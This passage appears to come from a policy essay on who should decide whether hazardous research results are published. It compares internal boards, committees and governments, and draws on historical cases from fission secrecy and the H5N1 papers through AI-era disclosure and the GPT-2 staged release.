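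The remaining remedy is to let the group, or one person in it, decide for everyone. Members can still disagree with the decision as long as they obey it, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias towards publishing. But the rule wouldn't improve that person's judgment, and the harmful result would still get out 16% of the time. A committee makes fewer mistakes than a single decision-maker, but it requires more people to know about the result.

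*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, rejects the whole approach and points out that the philosophers themselves concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. This objection is consistent with the model. If publishing a result is worth +1, having five people who can each act alone is excellent, because the result almost always comes out. Whether unilateral action does harm overall depends on how many of the results are harmful. In ordinary science few of them are, so the objection is strong. It is weaker for results that a lab has already singled out as hazardous, although the lab will have singled out some of them because they are embarrassing, and an employee who publishes one of those on her own may benefit everyone.

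### Eight candidates for the decision right

The people closest to a result know the most about it and usually gain the most from publishing it. People further from the work can decide more independently, but they know less about the result and take longer. The entries below are judgements about what is typical of each position, and a particular lab may differ.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Incentive | Speed | Accountability |
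|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Best on the result, patchy on threats | Low | Credit for publishing | Minutes | To the lab, after the event |
| Project lead | Good on the result | Low | Success of the project | Hours | To senior managers |
| Appointed coordinator | Good after a briefing | Moderate if from outside the project | Depends on who appoints them | Hours | Clear, because one person decides |
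| Committee | Broad but second-hand | Depends on the members | Whatever interest the members share | Days to weeks | Weak unless members sign their names |
| Safety or security officer | Good on threats | Moderate | Avoiding blame for a leak | Hours to days | To the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Broad, from summaries | Low | The company's lead and reputation | Hours, once told | To the board |
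| Board of directors | Thin, from management | Moderate | The company's interests or mission | Weeks | To shareholders and the courts |
| Government | Good on attackers, often thin on AI | High from the company, low from the state | Public safety, but also state power | Weeks to months | To voters and courts, often late |

A researcher understands the method but probably doesn't know whether a hostile group has been stuck for years on the step it supplies. An intelligence agency might know about the group but not understand the method. Whoever decides will therefore have to consult others, which increases the number of people who know the secret.

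The safety or security officer has the opposite incentive to the researcher's. Officers take the blame if a result leaks and get little thanks when a useful paper comes out safely, so an officer who decides alone will tend to withhold too much. Having the two decide together would offset some of each one's bias, provided neither can overrule the other.

A lab can appoint a coordinator to decide, a role that the AI company Conjecture included in its internal policy on information hazards. A coordinator can decide quickly, and few additional people need to learn about the result. But a coordinator who decides alone will make mistakes that a colleague might have caught, and someone who wants the secrets has to bribe or threaten only one employee.

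Within an hour, a chief executive can order every team to comply, but the same person is also responsible for keeping the company ahead of its rivals. If the chief executive rules that a cheaper training method is too dangerous to publish, the ruling is therefore poor evidence that the method is dangerous.

Directors are the natural check on a chief executive because they can dismiss one. However, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that many directors work part-time and rely on information from management. They may hear of a hazardous result only from the managers whose handling of it they are supposed to check.

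Only a government can make a decision that binds several labs. The unilateralist's curse applies to labs as well as to people, so if five labs discover the same method, even perfect committees at four of them can't stop the fifth from publishing it. Wasil and colleagues similarly argue that even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are highly cautious, the other 10% may be the most likely to go ahead with a dangerous system. But a government may want a result for its own spies or soldiers, in which case it is no longer a neutral judge of who else should have it.

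None of the eight options does well on every criterion, which is a reason to combine them. The decision chains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published all involve more than one of the eight.

### What experts favoured in 2023

Shared decisions already had wide support among specialists in 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They used "AGI labs" to mean companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May that year, 51 experts replied, about half of them from labs.

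One optional statement concerned *dual control*, the rule that at least two people should make critical decisions. Of the 38 experts who responded, 32 (84%) agreed and one disagreed, and the average rating was 1.43. The statement covered model development and deployment, with examples such as changing the training data, but didn't mention publication. Fifty of the 51 experts agreed with a separate statement that labs should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it.

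The 84% is not unusually high, because statements in the survey averaged 85% agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was high because the statements were abstract. They chose the experts partly from people they already knew of, and they didn't ask for reasons. Support for internal review stands out even against the high average, but it doesn't show who the experts think should decide once the review is finished.

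Dual control also blocks useful results, a drawback the statement left out. If two people must both approve a release, and each is independently wrong 16% of the time, a harmful result gets out about 2.5% of the time and a useful one stays secret 29% of the time. That may be a good tradeoff for a model's weights, where a mistake would be serious, but a poor one for routine papers.

Of the 51 experts surveyed, 50 wanted labs to commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them. About 73% thought labs should notify an appropriate state body before deployment, and 42% thought they should notify other labs, the lowest figure in the survey. Around 80% of those who responded favoured a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign at the time that the labs had either.

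### A review board that advises

Wasil and colleagues propose that each lab set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. In their example, five volunteers from these teams receive a paper before publication. They read the abstract and skim the relevant parts, and can exempt the paper at that point. Otherwise they read it in full, consider the short-term and long-term effects of sharing it, and write a report to the lab's leaders. They can recommend publishing, not publishing, or publishing a modified version, for instance without certain details of the training process.

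The board would have a fixed review period, perhaps two weeks, to limit the delay. OpenAI listed 18 publications for 2022, and Wasil and colleagues estimate that a board would send only three to ten major decisions to full review at the publication rates of the time. Labs now have far more to review, so the estimate is probably out of date. Researchers could also approach the board while planning a project or a large training run.

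The proposal lets each lab choose whether the board's decisions are binding. If they aren't, the lab's leaders still decide, and the board only gives them better information. Wasil and colleagues worry that members who know their leaders are excited about a paper may fear retaliation for opposing it. All the members are employees, so they may share the company's bias, and voting will not remove it. The board is also meant to consider both the company's interests and catastrophic risk, which makes it easy for members to confuse trade secrets with hazards. A lab could reduce this problem by asking the board for a separate opinion on each, so that its leaders can see which concern led to a recommendation to withhold.

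The board also increases the number of people who know the secret. If each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it, five reviewers who didn't already know it add nearly five percentage points to the risk of a leak. For most papers, the extra scrutiny is worth that risk. If a paper explains in detail how to make a weapon, the reviewers could work from a description that leaves out the steps.

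### A committee that must justify secrecy

Navaie proposes a different kind of committee for AI safety research. It meets when somebody wants to restrict a result, and it must fill in the five-part template describing the threat and the reasons for secrecy. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an expert from outside the organisation.

A company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but not if the study claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure. In that case, the committee needs a named external reviewer. If a lab uses the claim to justify deploying a model, or if the claim informs a governance decision, a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes has to decide. Navaie models this body on the review boards that approve research on human subjects.

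The committee then records its decision in a public log, including the level of disclosure, the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the members who signed it. The publication also lists members by name, so that responsibility falls on particular people rather than an anonymous institution.

Anyone who disagrees can appeal through a public channel for corrections. They can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the description of the threat doesn't support it, that the original committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction has outlasted its review date. A committee then hears the appeal, but only half of its members have to be new. On a panel of four, two people who made the original decision could sit again, and they would need only one more vote for a majority.

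The procedure protects mainly against excessive secrecy. The committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction, so a researcher who sees no danger can publish without asking anybody, and the unilateralist's curse largely remains. Wasil and colleagues' board has the opposite emphasis, since it reviews papers before publication but leaves no public record when a lab withholds one. The two could work together, with a quick check before publication and a public record of every refusal.

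Naming the members makes it harder for them to use danger as an excuse, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service a list of people who know the withheld material. A lab could avoid this by letting an outside auditor keep the names, though the public would then have to trust the auditor. The procedure covers AI safety research. Its requirements would be harder to apply to a commercial training method, because a company would resist showing the details to any outsider who might later work for a competitor.

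### Boards with the power to bind

In their paper on ethics boards, Schuett and colleagues consider who could overrule a company. They define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and one task they consider for it is overseeing model releases and publications.

An internal board consists of employees, who know the organisation and can get information easily. But senior managers can dissolve it, and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. An external board is either a separate body or a group of outsiders under contract, and the contract can make its decisions binding. The company could still publish against the board's decision, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking the contract. Schuett and colleagues think binding boards would probably be more effective, and that many companies would refuse to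 create one for that reason. The only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can reverse decisions about what appears on Facebook and Instagram.

Advisory boards have a poor record of restraining companies. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Google closed its external advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, amid protests about some of its members. These boards dealt with products, not secret research, but they show how easily a company can ignore a board it has set up.

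A company can also capture a board gradually. If it pays the board directly, it can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect arrangement such as Meta's, in which the company funds a trust several years in advance. They also advise that the board choose its own future members and that nobody be able to remove a member because of a decision. The company may still control what the board learns by withholding or delaying information, or by burying the important part in a long document.

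Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to adopt any decision if its voting rules require too large a majority or too many members present. The most important part of the contract is therefore the default that applies in a deadlock. If the company may publish unless the board objects, a deadlock lets it release the result, but if it needs the board's consent, a deadlock keeps the result secret.

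Ethics boards were also rather slow and large for this purpose. Axon's board met officially twice a year. Meta's board rules required eight weeks' notice for in-person meetings and, except in an emergency, two days' notice for remote ones. Most of the boards had between 10 and 20 members. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a result, a board of 20 has an 18% chance of at least one leak, so a small subcommittee would be a better choice for hazardous results.

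A company could keep the right to override the board. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors might do so if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. This would at least force the directors to take responsibility for the decision.

A board without legal power can still publish its objections, and its members can resign in protest. These threats work when the dispute is about drones in schools, because the public can understand the plan and be angry about it. They work badly for a hazardous research result, because members who resign can't explain why without revealing some of what they wanted to keep secret. Even an unexplained resignation may lead outsiders to look for the result.

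## How did physics, biology and computer security settle who decides?

Scientists and governments have tried several of these arrangements, but physicists had none of them in place at the start of 1939. That January, they learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a self-sustaining *chain reaction*, which might make a power station or a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had feared something like this since 1933. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

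### Fission, 1939–1940

The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the events in *Scientists with a secret* from the physicists' papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

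On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. In the letter, as Weart summarises it, Szilard was more tentative. He suggested that physicists should perhaps prevent publication, and promised a cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and Fermi didn't mention secrecy in a letter two days after Szilard's. In March the French team found the neutrons and published.

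Fermi and Szilard had meanwhile found them too. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues, and he asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled the French to propose a scheme. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

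Each team still decided whether to publish its own results, so the scheme needed everyone's consent. Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he expected other teams to publish first if his did not, which might have cost him funding for nuclear power research. The French also doubted that everyone would honour a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An inaccurate American press release had also led them to think that the main facts were already public. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives a slightly different reason, which is that a letter had reached *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

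Joliot's refusal illustrates the unilateralist's curse, though he was not just more optimistic than the others. He also doubted that they would keep their word. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, concluded that secrecy was hopeless and let its papers go ahead. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. This was too high, as the true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, three scientists alerted the authorities in two letters.

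### Breit's committee

A year later the US government still had no rule. When Szilard pressed its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard withheld his own paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back another. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb by predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission.

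In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same route. They hadn't connected their work on new elements with the fission problem. Asking authors to screen their own papers does not help in a case like this, because the danger depends on other people's unpublished work. Someone who sees all the papers is more likely to notice it.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed and set up a censorship committee within the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, and Weart to around the beginning of June. Breit then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. The members passed each paper around by mail, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, showing them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers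 eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had already noticed that not publishing was a real sacrifice for a young physicist without a reputation, and had suggested extra pay.

Within a few weeks the committee controlled all publication on fission in the United States, although it had no legal power and the government took no part. It needed the consent of only a few editors, whereas the 1939 scheme had needed every team in several countries to agree. The war also helped. After it broke out, French, British and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and by June 1940 German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

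An AI lab has no equivalent of the *Physical Review* editor, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers. It can post a result on its own website or put a cheaper training method straight into a product. Breit's reviewers were also colleagues of the people whose papers they read, whereas AI companies that sent unpublished methods to a committee of other companies' researchers would be giving trade secrets to competitors. A promise of eventual credit would also be a weak incentive for a firm that wants customers.

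### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The best-known success of this secrecy involved graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons so that they cause more fission but absorbs very few of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it extremely small. Szilard wanted to withhold the result, and Fermi lost his temper. Pegram, who had allowed the Columbia papers to be published a year earlier, asked Fermi to keep it secret.

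Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned instead to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American value might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war.

The Germans were misled by their own experiment. The silence deprived them of a number that might have made them check their work, though people often make a stronger claim about its effect. To benefit from that number, they would have had to trust an American paper over their own measurement and then build a reactor in wartime. Even a working reactor would only have given them a start on making plutonium.

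The evidence does show that the number was worth withholding. French and Soviet physicists also passed over carbon at first, so its suitability was not obvious. But after the fall of France, the British followed the French scientists who had escaped to England in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. The secret therefore kept useful information from a country already at war with Germany. Coordinated disclosure, which came much later, is partly a way to avoid this problem.

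### Secret from the moment of creation

Breit's committee could withhold a paper only after reading it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead made information about making or using atomic weapons secret by default, as soon as anyone produced it, a rule often called *born secret*. A new government body, the Atomic Energy Commission, could release whatever it judged safe. A physicist with a new idea about bombs no longer had the right to decide whether to share it, even if no official had ever seen it.

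Many of the people who had built the bomb thought the government was trying to keep too much secret. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the Manhattan Project veterans who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They reasoned that Soviet scientists could discover the same facts, so secrecy would gain only a little time and have serious drawbacks. By 1946 the army itself wanted to relax its wartime restrictions and release useful results where it could do so safely, according to a statement that APS News (2024) quotes.

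A born-secret rule leaves researchers no discretion, so it works only for a category of information that a legislature can define in advance. Bomb design is fairly easy to separate from the rest of physics. In AI, the same method may make a model better both at designing pathogens and at doing homework, and a law broad enough to cover that method would also cover much of the software industry.

### Bird flu, 2011–2012

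In autumn 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both teams had produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads in people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

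Several bodies shared the power to decide. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, could only advise. According to a press statement from the NSABB (2012), its recommendations went to the NIH director and the health secretary, and the health department decided after consulting the rest of the government. The journals controlled what they printed. In December the board recommended publishing the H5N1 findings without the details that could help someone misuse them. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported that NIH agreed and that both journals held the papers even though the advice was nonbinding.

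Redaction was difficult in practice because flu researchers and health officials had good reasons to want the missing details. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the journals accepted redaction in principle only if the US government developed a new way to share those details. Months later, the board still described a "critical need" for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Without one, there were few options between publishing everything and telling almost nobody.

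The authors presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board then reversed its position. All the members now favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

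The two sides disagreed mainly about what the paper showed. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The minority thought they did, and believed the paper would directly help someone misuse the research. The majority also expected the findings to improve monitoring of bird flu and feared that redaction would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, so health officials watching for the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones.

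In April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that full publication could go forward (Medical Xpress, 2012). If every board member had held a veto, Fouchier's paper would have stayed secret.

The reversal doesn't prove that the first advice was wrong, since the papers and the evidence had both changed. Some of the new information came from the researchers, who wanted to publish, and some was secret, so outsiders couldn't fully check the reasoning, but they could read the vote and both sets of arguments. An AI lab that decides internally doesn't have to publish a vote or its arguments. It also has no outside funder with as much influence as NIH had here, and it can make its results public without a journal.

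### Screening before the experiment

By the time the NSABB saw the bird flu papers, the viruses already existed and several people knew how to make them. The board complained about this, saying that researchers should identify such problems early, and certainly before a manuscript is ready. The US government released a new policy in the same week. Later policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024 built up a system in which the investigator screens the work first, then an institutional committee does.

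The 2024 policy would have combined the rules for research with an obvious potential for misuse with those for work on enhanced pathogens. Institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The deadline passed in early September with no new policy. That month Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

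The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. These include making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so the question would now come up before anyone carried out an experiment like Fouchier's. Research that only might have such results can still receive funding after several people have reviewed it.

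| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Judges whether the work fits the definition, or might, and attests to the answer in writing |
| Institutional committee of at least five experts | Weighs risks and benefits with the investigator, and helps write a plan to prevent a dangerous result |
| Independent federal review body | Recommends for or against, within 90 days where practicable |
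| Funding agency | Checks the attestations, looks for cases the others missed, and decides whether to pay |

The first step relies on investigators to recognise a danger in their own work, and the Berkeley paper showed in 1940 that they may not. The federal body may therefore audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, which still leaves at least three-quarters unaudited. An investigator whose work may have crossed the threshold for dangerous research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to report can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal life-science funding.

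Most of this system doesn't exist yet. Counted from the policy's date, the deadlines are 18 October 2026 for agencies to create the federal review body and mid-January 2027 for institutions to set up their committees. The suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the reviews are in place. The policy requires the review body to provide its members' names and confirm they have no conflicts of interest. A critic in Infection Control Today (2026) asked "who chooses who sits at the table" and what gap another committee would fill.

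The policy explicitly includes information hazards in its definition of serious consequences, but it deals mainly with whether scientists do the research. It leaves publication largely to journals, which "could consider" stricter review of risky papers.

The parallel with AI labs is limited in two ways. The system depends on federal money, so a private company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it. The ban also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Under the current exemption, the ban does not cover a lab whose model designs a dangerous virus that no one plans to make. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

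### Software flaws and the deadline

In computer security, the person who discovers a flaw usually makes the first decision about sharing it. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker privately, waits for a fix, and then tells the public. The finder also sets a deadline for the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has long given makers 90 days.

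The deadline matters because the maker's interests differ from the public's. A company may prefer to leave an embarrassing flaw unfixed while its users stay exposed. With a deadline, the company can delay publication but can't prevent it. If the deadline passes without a fix, attackers and users learn of the flaw at the same time. That is bad for those users, but it gives other makers a reason to fix flaws quickly.

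The custom is not fully settled. In a Microsoft Research podcast, the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian said that people at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, still complain of mistreatment when they try to report flaws in products such as pacemakers.

Governments also find flaws, and an unpatched flaw can let their spies into a foreign network. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, a 2017 charter, set up a process for deciding whether to tell the maker about a flaw or temporarily keep it secret for intelligence, military or police work. According to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017), an interagency Equities Review Board considers defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. The charter gives priority to the public's interest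 in cybersecurity.

This arrangement suits a decision-maker that would benefit from secrecy, because the people who want to use the flaw have to argue with those who want it fixed. But they all work for the same government, and none of them represents the foreign users whose computers stay exposed. An AI company could similarly make its commercial staff argue openly with its safety staff over a result, although they would all still share an employer.

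AI has made the question more urgent because models can now find software flaws quickly, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says that an executive order of June 2026 created a federal clearinghouse for reports of such flaws. According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run the clearinghouse and are meant to work with companies to check, disclose and repair the flaws. Before the launch, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, warned that the clearinghouse might either support coordinated disclosure or quietly compete with it. The Department of War has military uses for unpatched flaws, so developers will want to know whether the clearinghouse must pass every report to the software's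 maker, and how soon.

Coordinated disclosure works well when an AI lab finds a bug in someone else's browser or a trick that defeats another company's safeguards. It is a poor fit when the lab finds that its own model helps with weapons, because the lab is then both the finder and the maker, and no outsider is holding it to a deadline. It also doesn't fit a discovery such as a cheaper training method, since there is nobody to notify and no flaw to repair.

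### An outside gatekeeper for protein designs

In late 2023 two Microsoft researchers, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, found a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, similar to a software flaw. Companies that make DNA to order check each request for sequences that resemble known toxins and pathogens. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin, changing its building blocks while keeping its predicted shape, and so perhaps its function, much the same. They generated thousands of variants on a computer, and these got past the screening software at two major DNA companies.

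The team borrowed its response from computer security. It told a few officials and companies about the problem, helped them improve the software, and later tested redesigned versions of 72 proteins. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The researchers worked confidentially with their partners for ten months before they told DNA companies worldwide. They spent far longer deciding what to publish than on the first fix. Some experts they consulted wanted full openness so that other people could build on the work, while others wanted restraint.

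The team withheld some sensitive details from the paper it submitted to *Science* and explained why. The peer reviewers asked to see more. The researchers then adopted the kind of controlled access that the bird flu board had wanted in 2012. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and an independent non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls access to the rest.

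The team divided the withheld material into three tiers by how much each item would help an attacker who could already use the public tools. The first tier contains the redesigned sequences. The second adds whether the screening software caught each sequence, which would show an attacker which designs to try. The third contains the code that produces the sequences. This approach also let the team release more than it first had. Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, said that much of the information missing from the December 2024 preprint is in the final paper.

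An expert biosecurity committee reviews each request through IBBIS. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. Alexanian described the test as a search for reasons to keep people out, so a scientist from a recognised institution with a sensible purpose should usually get in. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why, and they can reply.

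Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's account of the scheme, presents it mainly as a way to make access last. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes, and there is a procedure for releasing material once the risk has fallen. A group of authors can't promise any of this, because its members change jobs, lose interest and eventually die.

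Horvitz gives no separate reason for handing over the decisions themselves, but independence is an obvious advantage. If the authors had kept that power, they would have chosen who could check their own paper. One of them works for Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, and might have had to rule on a request from a competitor. Because the money comes from an endowment, Microsoft also can't threaten to cut off next year's funding if it dislikes a decision. The authors gave up only part of their control, though, since they had already decided what to publish and which tier each file belonged in.

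IBBIS can restrict access to the files, but anyone can read that open tools once defeated the screening, and a skilled person could rebuild the method. The authors could accept this because the DNA companies had already improved their defences. James Diggans, the author from Twist, pointed out that the tools in the study were already two years old, and wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

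An AI lab could use a similar gatekeeper for the transcripts of a weapons test, which outsiders need to see to check the lab's conclusion. It would be much less willing to use one for a cheaper training method, because a committee it didn't control would then decide which competitors could see the method.

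## How have AI developers decided what to publish?

AI developers have mostly decided among themselves what to publish, and their habits changed considerably between 2018 and 2026. In 2018, researchers expected one another to publish nearly everything. A small institute in California was one of the first to do the opposite.

### Secret by default at MIRI, 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, does theoretical research on how to build a superintelligent AI safely. In November 2018 it announced that its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected the release to help with safety. MIRI's leaders worried that insights into how to make powerful AI safe might also help somebody build it sooner. They also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to keep asking whether they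 could share their ideas.

Under MIRI's rule of secrecy by default, an over-optimistic researcher can't simply post a result, which removes much of the unilateralist's curse. But nobody has to justify keeping a harmless result secret, and outsiders can't check work they never see. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on its main non-public line of research. The problems were very hard, so secrecy may not have been the reason, but few outsiders were in a position to help. The rule was also easier for MIRI to follow than it would be for a company, because MIRI lived on donations and had no product to sell.

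### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a few lines of text for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a version with 117 million, along with a paper and some code, but withheld the larger models, the training code and the data. It said it was concerned about malicious uses, such as generating misleading news articles and abusive posts. In May it called its plan a *staged release*, in which it would gradually publish larger versions and watch for harm between releases.

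Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about how this came about. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, described an informal process in which many people at the company tried the model during 2018 and argued about what they saw. Some said the company should not release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Brexit and shared samples with colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

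Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron said the decision was also "a symbolic thing", because staff expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding things back before then. OpenAI was fairly open about this and called the decision an experiment in its announcement. It was also in a hurry, because Google researchers had listed writing realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar model in January, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject first.

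Many critics doubted that GPT-2 was special enough to withhold. AI advances in small steps, so it is hard to say which step makes a model dangerous. One researcher mocked the decision on Twitter, writing "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score for predicting Wikipedia text by only 0.8.

### How long the delay lasted

Staged release works only if others who can build a similar model also wait to release it. Training a copy of GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in rented computing, which many research groups could afford.

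| 2019 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Built Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news; released the training code and smaller versions, and gave the largest to researchers who emailed |
| June | Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate | Announced a copy of GPT-2 and a plan to release it, then changed his mind |
| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | Released a copy with 1.5 billion parameters |
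| August | NVIDIA | Released code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but not the model |
| September | Salesforce | Released a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was easier to steer |
| November | OpenAI | Released the largest GPT-2 |

Leahy's case shows how far OpenAI's influence reached. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and suspected OpenAI of hoarding information out of greed. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, spoke to him and described possible misuses in more detail than the company had published, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing his copy. Then a MIRI researcher told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, and that what mattered was whether labs learned to wait before they built something worse. Leahy agreed at once and kept his copy private, though it later proved much weaker than the original. He later co-founded Conjecture, the company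 whose policy on information hazards provides for a coordinator.

The Brown students had no such conversation. They emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice, got no reply and published. The Salesforce team consulted a non-profit about the ethics of release but didn't contact OpenAI's policy staff.

Google's cloud business also helped to shorten the delay. Its computers trained all four of the models from universities, students and Salesforce, and it let Leahy and the Brown students use them for free. Leahy put the value of his share at about $43,000. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off its chips, and that the team supplying them had asked for a quiet release. A company that sells computing power benefits when people copy other labs' models, whatever its own researchers think about publication.

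Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded something like the largest GPT-2, and calls the episode a partial success. Some groups withheld their models, although Cameron thought NVIDIA was mainly avoiding bad publicity. In November OpenAI reported that the feared flood of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms. This is weak evidence either way, because the model may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have helped. Comparable models had also been freely available for only about ten weeks.

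### The papers that went out anyway

In 2020 OpenAI published papers showing that a much larger model, trained with much more data and computing power, gained impressive new abilities. It kept that model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where customers could send it text and receive replies but couldn't download it. This protected the model, but the papers had already revealed that scaling worked. Some researchers later argued that this finding was more dangerous than the model itself because it sped up the whole field.

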